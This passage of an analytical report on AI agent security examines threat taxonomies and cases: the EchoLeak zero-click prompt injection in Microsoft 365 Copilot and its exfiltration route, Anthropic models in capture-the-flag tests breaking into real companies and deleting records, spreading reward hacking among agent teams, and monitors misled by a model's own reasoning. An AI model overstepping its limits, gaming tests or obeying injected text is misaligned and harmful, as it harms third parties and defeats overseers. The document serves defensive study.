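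The slower contract theft would affect memory, reasoning and tools. The attack enters where the agent reads outside text, and it violates the integrity of stored knowledge, the limits on authorised actions, and confidentiality. Researchers can label all three layers the text moves through instead of choosing one. But the labels have no order, so they don't show that the false note came before the theft, whereas Chu's time spans at least show the delay.

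Baek and colleagues then asked which threats researchers had tested. They selected 22 studies that ran attacks on agents and released code, attack prompts or other material that others could inspect. Sixteen used a single agent and six used several. Only seven of the 22 tested a defence. Most of the work covered prompt injection, jailbreaks, memory poisoning and attacks through tools, while human oversight, governance and attacks that persist across sessions received less attention.

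The two surveys agree that researchers know much more about attacks on one agent's model, memory and tools than about groups of agents, governance or slow attacks. A smaller review shows a similar gap for outside components. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (2026) puts 13 of its 19 representative studies in the layers for context and tools, and two in the ecosystem layer.

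This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the surveys draw on many of the same papers, including AgentDojo, AgentPoison and MCPTox. Baek and colleagues also excluded studies that released no materials. They say the gaps they report describe the selected studies and may not exist in the whole field, while Chu's conclusions are less cautious.

The clearest disagreement is about benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks with a way to score the results. Chu lists ten for agent security and finds that none covers T3 or T4, so nobody can measure progress against slow attacks. Baek and colleagues list eleven, only four of which are on Chu's list. Two benchmarks missing from Chu's list narrow the gap but don't close it. AgentLAB, which Baek and colleagues include, plants false memories in one phase and tests in a later scenario whether the agent retrieves and acts on them. This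 is close to the slower contract theft, although the later scenario may not be a new session. The other is BackdoorLLM, a benchmark for hidden triggers in models, which Chu describes and counts under T4 but leaves off the list of agent benchmarks.

Baek and colleagues also show that a count of papers can reveal little about a layer. They describe two studies of coordination that reached different results about agents arranged in a chain. In one, attackers altered messages between agents, and chains were particularly vulnerable. In the other, one agent tried to extract private data from the others, and chains were among the arrangements that leaked less. A standard that recommended or banned chains because of one study would not account for the danger examined in the other.

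### Whether taxonomies steer research

A standards body could draw research to a neglected part of an agent by naming it as a category if researchers use published categories to choose their topics, but naming it will change little if the categories only describe what researchers already study. The surveys cannot show which is the case because they provide counts of papers but not researchers' reasons for writing them.

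Benchmarks are the most plausible way for a taxonomy to influence what researchers study. Once someone turns a category into a set of tasks, other researchers have a ready experiment and a score to beat. Governments have used this method deliberately. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) recounts that NIST spent more than $6.5 million on a face recognition challenge between 1993 and 1998 to attract researchers to a technology that the Defense Department wanted. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites a finding by Koch and colleagues that machine learning research increasingly concentrates on a few datasets from a few powerful institutions.

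*The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) shows by experiment that the choice of tasks also affects which methods look good. A filter for incoming mail could score very well on single-session tests but do nothing about a false note already in the agent's memory. This evidence shows that benchmarks can direct research, but not that a taxonomy led anyone to build a particular benchmark.

Taxonomies could also influence what researchers study if a funding agency copied their headings into a call for proposals. But *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), which studied targeted calls from the US National Institutes of Health, found that getting scientists to change topic even slightly takes substantial funding. A summary by the American Economic Association explains that scientists mostly pursue calls close to their existing work. The effect of similarity to a call was roughly 100 times as large for scientists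 in the top 1% of similarity as for those at the 80th percentile.

Large sums can still increase the amount of research. In 2004, California set aside $3 billion over ten years for stem cell research. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* estimates that the state then produced 20% more publications on the subject than it would have without the policy. It is less certain whether such effects last. Science|Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape...* reports that targeted grant calls in Switzerland and Norway did not change what scientists studied in the longer term.

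Most studies of research funding concern medicine and biology, as *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* points out. A security researcher may switch topics more cheaply than a biologist, since testing a new attack on an agent needs no new laboratory, but a taxonomy by itself offers no money to do so.

Authors may also use a taxonomy to present work they had already chosen to do. A paper on hidden instructions looks more important if its introduction mentions that OWASP ranks prompt injection first. Someone who later counts citations might then conclude that OWASP inspired the experiment, even if the authors added the reference after running it.

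The opposite explanation is that researchers study what they can test, so categories that are easier to test get more research. AgentDojo has 629 security cases, each of which fits into one session. Chu recommends at least five changes of session between planting an attack and triggering it, which means at least six sessions per case, or 3,774 for 629 cases. Gradual drift is even harder to test. Chu cites simulations in which an agent's behaviour changed significantly after about 1,000 interactions, so 629 trials would take about 629,000. Some attacks are also easier to score than others. A program can check whether a contract went to the wrong address, but not whether a company could work out who was responsible.

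The order of events favours this explanation in at least two cases. Perez and Ribeiro's paper on prompt injection, which Chu cites, dates from 2022, a year before OWASP's first list for language models. Research on the ecosystem layer grew after the Model Context Protocol came into wide use and gave researchers many public tool servers to examine. MCPTox, which tests agents against poisoned tool descriptions, appeared in August 2025, four months before OWASP's list for agents. However, older OWASP lists already covered plugins and suppliers, so they may have had some influence.

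No known study separates these explanations for security taxonomies, but a suitable method exists. *A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) applies difference-in-differences to citation data, comparing the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period.

OWASP's revisions offer a chance to try it. Model theft had its own entry in the 2023 list for language models and lost it in the 2025 edition. Suppose that papers on model theft then rose from 40 to 44 a year, while papers on a similar attack whose status did not change rose from 40 to 52. The estimated effect of losing the entry would be

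(44 − 40) − (52 − 40) = −8

papers a year. This is valid only if the two topics would otherwise have grown equally. OWASP's volunteers may have merged the entry because interest in model theft was already fading, in which case the list recorded the decline and did not cause it. A researcher could check for this by comparing how fast the two topics grew before the 2025 edition, and could repeat the comparison for system prompt leakage, which gained an entry in the same revision.

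## Failures that crossed layers

Researchers mostly test one part of an agent at a time. Baek and colleagues warn that describing a threat along a single dimension, such as the component it affects, can obscure an attack's path through the system. Two well-documented cases let us compare such paths with the categories meant to describe them. One is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the other is a series of security tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies.

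### One email through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft and Aim published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study of the flaw, reports no evidence that anyone used it against a real victim.

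EchoLeak resembles the contract theft from the office assistant, except that Copilot could not send mail, so the data had to leave another way. An employee only had to ask Copilot a question that led its search to retrieve the hostile email, and did not have to click on anything.

| Boundary | Normal job of the part at the boundary | What crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet to mailbox | The mail server delivers messages that contain no malware | A stranger's text |
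| Mailbox to prompt | The search finds material related to the employee's question | The same text, now next to internal documents |
| Prompt to answer | The model writes an answer based on everything in the prompt | Internal data, inside a reference to an outside address |
| Answer to screen | The program displays the answer and loads any images | An automatic request containing the data |
| Company to internet | The browser allows requests to approved services, one of which fetches outside content | The data |

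Most of these parts did what Microsoft had built them to do. Two safeguards followed their rules but did not achieve their purpose. A classifier for injected prompts let the email through because it read like ordinary business correspondence, and a filter that removed outside links from answers did not recognise every form of link. Ravia (2025) writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that, to Aim's knowledge, no setting available to a customer's administrators could have prevented the leak.

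Fixing one step of an attack does not necessarily prevent the attack. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw that also let an attack move from an email through the inbox to an outside link, although the victim had to click the link. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim's researchers reached the same result through different steps.

An attack can also bypass the company's monitoring. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which hidden text in an email made ChatGPT's research agent send inbox data to an outside address. The agent sent the data from the provider's servers, so logs from the victim's browser and computer might not show the transfer.

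### Security tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar cases. It described three on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and disclosed a fourth on 9 September.

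All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into another machine on a test network and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open. Anthropic also did not specify in the prompts which systems the models were allowed to attack.

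- Claude Opus 4.7 had a fictional target with the same name as a real company's website. In four runs it attacked the real company, took credentials and user data, and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in less than an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
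- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after its written reasoning concluded that the system was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems in January 2026 after it had been unable to abort its task.

In July, Anthropic classified the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. The models' written reasoning had repeatedly described their surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that classification in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, after examining the first three cases in depth.

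Anthropic's researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and concedes that it should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own account.

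The new diagnosis led to different remedies. In July Anthropic mainly proposed closer checks on test environments. In September it added new tests for biased reasoning and more training that rewards a model for giving up on an impossible task. It also disclosed that it had trained a version of Mythos 5 with some such exercises but released one without them, partly because employees found the released version more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving them out a mistake.

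Another incident suggests that the models' behaviour was at fault as well as the open connection. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. A closed connection would still have prevented the four incidents in Irregular's exercises. Anthropic calls the configuration error the proximate cause and the models' misbehaviour a second failure that the error exposed.

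### How existing schemes classify the two cases

OWASP itself uses EchoLeak as its example of goal hijack, as Sotiropoulos and colleagues wrote when they launched the agent list. The other placements below are based on each scheme's definitions, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

| Scheme | EchoLeak | What this hides | Anthropic's test incidents | What this hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
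| MAESTRO | Cross-layer: layers 2 (data), 6 (security) and 7 (ecosystem) | How the data left through the display and an approved service | Layer 4 (infrastructure), though no listed threat fits | The models' behaviour |
| OWASP agent list | ASI01, goal hijack | The same exit route | ASI10, rogue agents | The open connection and the missing limits on targets |
| LASM | Layer 4 (tools) or layer 3 (memory) | The display and the network, which have no layer | Layer 2 (cognitive); no time span fits well | The test environment, which has no layer |
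| NIST's attack taxonomy | Indirect prompt injection, NISTAML.015 | Weaknesses in the surrounding software | No entry, because there was no attacker | The whole incident |
| Control incident, as NIST, NSA and CISA define it | No, because an outsider supplied the instruction | How much internal data Copilot could reach | Probably yes | The operators' mistakes |

MAESTRO describes EchoLeak fairly well because it allows for cross-layer threats. Huang lists the evasion of AI security tools under layer 6, which fits the classifier that missed the email. But all six threats Huang lists for layer 4 are attacks. A team working through them would check whether someone could tamper with the test machines, and might never check whether a colleague had left the connection open.

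Chu's time spans measure the gap between planting an attack and the harm it causes. For EchoLeak, that gap is zero measured from when Copilot retrieves the email, but it could be weeks measured from when the email arrives. In the test incidents, nobody planted an attack, so the gap has no obvious starting point.

Under the US agencies' definition, a control incident occurs only when an agent breaks its operator's rules or limits. Nobody told the models to attack real companies, but their prompts included instructions to attack something and no limits on where they could look. A developer that wanted to keep its count of control incidents low could argue that the models had broken no rule. Vague instructions would then make incidents both more likely and harder to classify.

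Classifying an attack step by step captures more of its path. Reddy and Gujral assigned OWASP codes to each step of EchoLeak and needed five of the ten categories in OWASP's 2023 list for language models. Ravia named three codes and considered prompt injection the best fit. Both analyses include LLM02, but Ravia's codes fit the 2025 list better than the 2023 list, so LLM02 probably refers to a different risk in each analysis.

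EchoLeak's classification in public vulnerability records also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute last modified in August 2025, classes it as command injection (CWE-77). GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* contains Microsoft's entry as updated in February 2026, which uses the broader category of injection (CWE-74). Neither category describes how the data got out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft scored the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5.

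### Cheating that spreads between agents

Engineers could at least point to something to repair in Copilot and in Irregular's exercises. In a group of agents, a failure can also come from how the agents share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 preregistered experiments on this problem, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents. (An agent that worked for several rounds counts once per round.)

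Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could run tests on its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to write code for particular test inputs and had to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An agent cheated if, for example, its program returned the wrong answer only for the input in the faulty test.

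Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and the results here come from several of those. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In a team, each agent could open a shared record of its teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the code had been accepted.

| What the agent could see in the record | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
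| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed and almost always rejected | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, so an audit of the reviewer alone would find only one failure. But the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected code from the record would stop the cheating from spreading.

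Cheating also began without an example to copy. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 agents working alone cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

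Vaid offers two explanations, and both may be right. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which would explain why changing only the label has such a large effect. The cheat also provides a method that works, which would explain why many agents copied even rejected cheats.

Agents working alone rarely cheated, even though they had the same kind of faulty test. The test may still be a defective component, and correcting it might remove the reason to cheat, but it does not by itself explain the team's behavior. A developer that evaluated each agent separately would measure a rate close to 7% and could badly underestimate how often a team would cheat.

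The rates depend heavily on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds when honest agents posted no warnings. On another, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the results do not show how often such cheating starts or spreads in companies.

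After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents still cheated if the record did not label the cheat, but 82% did if the record had already labelled it as accepted. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation, at 70% compared with 32% for those that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% compared with 32%. A company could therefore show acceptance labels only after hidden tests and start a new conversation for each task.

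Cascading failures (ASI08) is probably the closest category in OWASP's agent list. The problem would fall in LASM's coordination layer, but the threats Chu lists there mainly involve compromised or colluding agents, and Vaid's agents were neither. NIST's attack taxonomy doesn't cover the problem because there is no attacker.

### Why separate checks mislead

Suppose a company protects its office assistant with a mail filter, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, and a monitor that reads the model's requests. In tests, each safeguard misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

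0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1%. That is 10 attacks in 10,000.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks use wording that sounds like an ordinary business request, and that this defeats all three safeguards. At least 5% of attacks get through, or 500 in 10,000. Each safeguard can still have the same overall miss rate of 10%, if it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 ≈ 0.10.

Even if the safeguards fail independently on those remaining attacks, the total that gets through is

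0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501.

This success rate is about fifty times the first estimate, although the separate test reports look identical. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would not help much. Someone who assumed that the four safeguards failed independently would expect one attack in 10,000 to succeed, but at least 500 would.

An assessor can detect the difference by sending the same attacks through all the safeguards together. If 5% of attacks succeed, 59 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Supporting the optimistic figure takes far more testing. An assessor would need about 3,000 attacks without a success to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.1%. Even then, the attacks have to resemble those the company will face. A real attacker who finds wording that works will use it every time, so the 5% success rate could approach 100%.

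Anthropic found a shared cause of this kind when it tested whether its monitors would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. One monitor, which reads transcripts after the event, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the transcripts included the model's written reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. That reasoning contained the false claim that everything was simulated. The claim accompanied the harmful actions and also misled the monitor meant to catch them.

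The monitor also depended on what the internal research model wrote. Anthropic thinks the monitor would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model eventually wrote that it had caused real harm. A separate classifier, which blocks dangerous actions in Anthropic's coding product, would have stopped only 7% of this model's actions. Anthropic suggests the actions looked like a normal exercise, which the classifier's instructions allow.

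The assumption that the test environment was sealed also weakened several safeguards before the tests began. Anthropic ran the models without the cybersecurity classifiers it uses in its products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Those classifiers would have blocked the three main incidents. Leaving them out was safe only if the environment was sealed. It was not, and neither company had checked this properly or watched the logs in real time.

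EchoLeak shows another reason why safeguards may not fail independently. The safeguards it bypassed had different weaknesses, but the researchers could study each one until they found a gap. A low miss rate on random attacks offers little protection against someone who can choose the attack.

McCullough had already shown that two secure systems can leak when connected, so properties of the parts may not carry over to the whole. Chu's argument for defending each layer separately applies only when an attack leaves the data in every other layer unchanged, but in both cases above the harm came from crossing layers.

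### Attack graphs and information-flow tracking

An attack graph maps the steps available to an attacker. Each point is a situation, such as "the attacker's text is in the prompt", and each arrow is a step from one situation to another. An analyst looks for routes from the attacker's starting point to the loss, then for the fewest steps that must be prevented to block every route.

A stranger's text might enter the office assistant's prompt through incoming mail, a saved note or a message from the supplier's scheduling agent. The contract might leave in an email, in an automatic request like the one in EchoLeak, or in a message to the supplier's agent. Three ways in and three ways out make nine routes. A perfect filter on incoming mail blocks three of them, and holding every attachment for approval also blocks three. One route uses both incoming and outgoing mail, so together the two controls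 block five routes and leave four open.

All nine routes pass through a prompt that contains both the stranger's text and the contract, so software that never puts the two in the same prompt blocks them all. Reddy and Gujral recommend this kind of separation as their first defence against EchoLeak, but acknowledge that an assistant may then ignore relevant information.

An attack graph includes only the steps that an analyst thinks of. An analyst who did not know that an approved Microsoft service could fetch outside content would have left out the last part of EchoLeak. A graph that starts with an attacker would also miss the test incidents, although an analyst could instead start with the model and ask what it could reach.

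Information-flow tracking enforces rules along a route while the system runs. The software labels each piece of data by its source and secrecy, and anything made from several pieces gets the least trusted source and the highest secrecy among them. If the assistant saves a note after reading a stranger's email, the note keeps the label "outside" when it returns to the prompt the next day. If the model then generates a request to send the contract, the request is labeled "outside" and "confidential", and the software can refuse it or refer it to a person.

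The idea is close to the Orange Book's mandatory access control, and NIST's control catalogue already includes it as AC-4, "information flow enforcement". Reddy and Gujral cite AC-4 for three of the steps in EchoLeak. An auditor could therefore have asked about the missing protection, but only if someone had thought to apply AC-4 to text inside a prompt.

Tracking is difficult because a language model mixes everything it reads. The software usually cannot determine which sentence influenced a request, so it has to assume that all of them did. After the assistant has read mail for an hour, nearly everything it produces would be labeled "outside", and employees would have to approve so many requests that they might stop reading them. Using separate conversations for separate tasks would reduce the problem. Tracking would do little about the cheating in Vaid's teams, because the copied code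 came from trusted colleagues.

### One step of STPA on the office assistant

The Australian-led guidance recommends System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed for accidents in which every component may have worked as specified. STPA treats safety as a control problem and has four steps. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. Third, they identify how each control action could be unsafe. Fourth, they ask what could cause those unsafe actions.

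The third step uses four standard questions. For the office assistant's action "send a company file", the answers might be:

| Question | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| What if the assistant does not do it? | A signed contract misses its deadline |
| What if it does it when it should not? | A contract goes to an address that no employee chose |
| What if the timing or order is wrong? | A draft goes out before the legal department approves it |
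| What if it stops too soon or continues too long? | A former supplier keeps receiving updated price lists |

Each answer becomes a requirement. The second might become "the assistant must not send a company file to an address that no employee has chosen or approved". In the fourth step the team looks for ways this could happen anyway, such as a hidden instruction, a false note in memory, an outdated address book or a model that confuses two similar names. The requirement covers all of them, whether or not there is an attacker. The first question also guards against the easy mistake of making the assistant safe by stopping it from sending anything.

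The same questions apply to the Anthropic incidents. One control action was "start a test without the usual safeguards", which is unsafe whenever the internet connection is open. The analysts would then ask how Anthropic or Irregular would find out that it was open, and in July, they would not have found out. This analysis relies on hindsight, so it does not prove that an STPA team would have asked the question in time.

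STPA is also harder to use in a contract than a list of controls. It takes skilled people a lot of time, and two teams may produce different results. An auditor can confirm that a supplier did the analysis and met the resulting requirements, but cannot easily tell whether the team missed a dangerous action.

### Why layers are still useful

Many recent layer models account for these paths. Huang's original article on MAESTRO covers cross-layer threats, and Chu traces three sequences of layers that attacks may follow. In one, a compromised external component puts a hidden trigger into the model, and the trigger later changes the agent's plans.

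*Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, a 2026 review by Luyao Xu and Xiang Chen, uses layers to describe the course of an attack. An attack enters through the agent's context, causes actions through its tools, persists in its stored state, and spreads through connected services and automatic tasks. The path can loop because stored text later returns to the context.

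Xu and Chen find that existing defences do not match this pattern. Most research on defences tries to filter or structure the prompt text, which only discourages bad behaviour, while stronger controls such as sandboxes usually apply to tools. Developers have mostly designed these defences separately. In the review's small sample of 19 representative studies, eight involve more than one layer, but only two propose a full defence. One filters poisoned documents and the other checks an agent's planned actions.

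The review illustrates the problem using OpenClaw, an agent framework that assembles its prompts from several sources, keeps files between sessions and can run tasks on a schedule. Hostile text in a workspace file leads the agent to misuse a tool, which writes more of the attacker's text into the workspace. The agent loads that text in a later session, and a scheduled task repeats the harmful action without anyone watching. Checking that the agent has permission to use the tool does not establish that a particular use is safe, and the task's contents can change without exceeding a limit on how often it runs. Xu and Chen based the scenario on OpenClaw's documentation and call it plausible, but did not test it.

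This scenario would be hard to explain, or to draw as an attack graph, without names for the context, the tools, the stored files and the scheduler. Layers also help a company find the people who know how each part works. But it is dangerous for an assessor to treat a pass for every layer as a pass for the whole system.

A taxonomy can also name failures that cross from one part of a system to another. Ravia calls EchoLeak an "LLM Scope Violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares this with buffer overflows, software flaws in which a program writes data past the space reserved for it. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows on the stack, one region of a program's memory, they could build a specific defence against them. Aim sells protection against scope violations, so it benefits if buyers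 adopt the term. But the definition is easy to turn into a test of a complete agent. A tester can put a secret in an internal file, send the agent an email from outside, and check whether the email can determine what happens to the secret.
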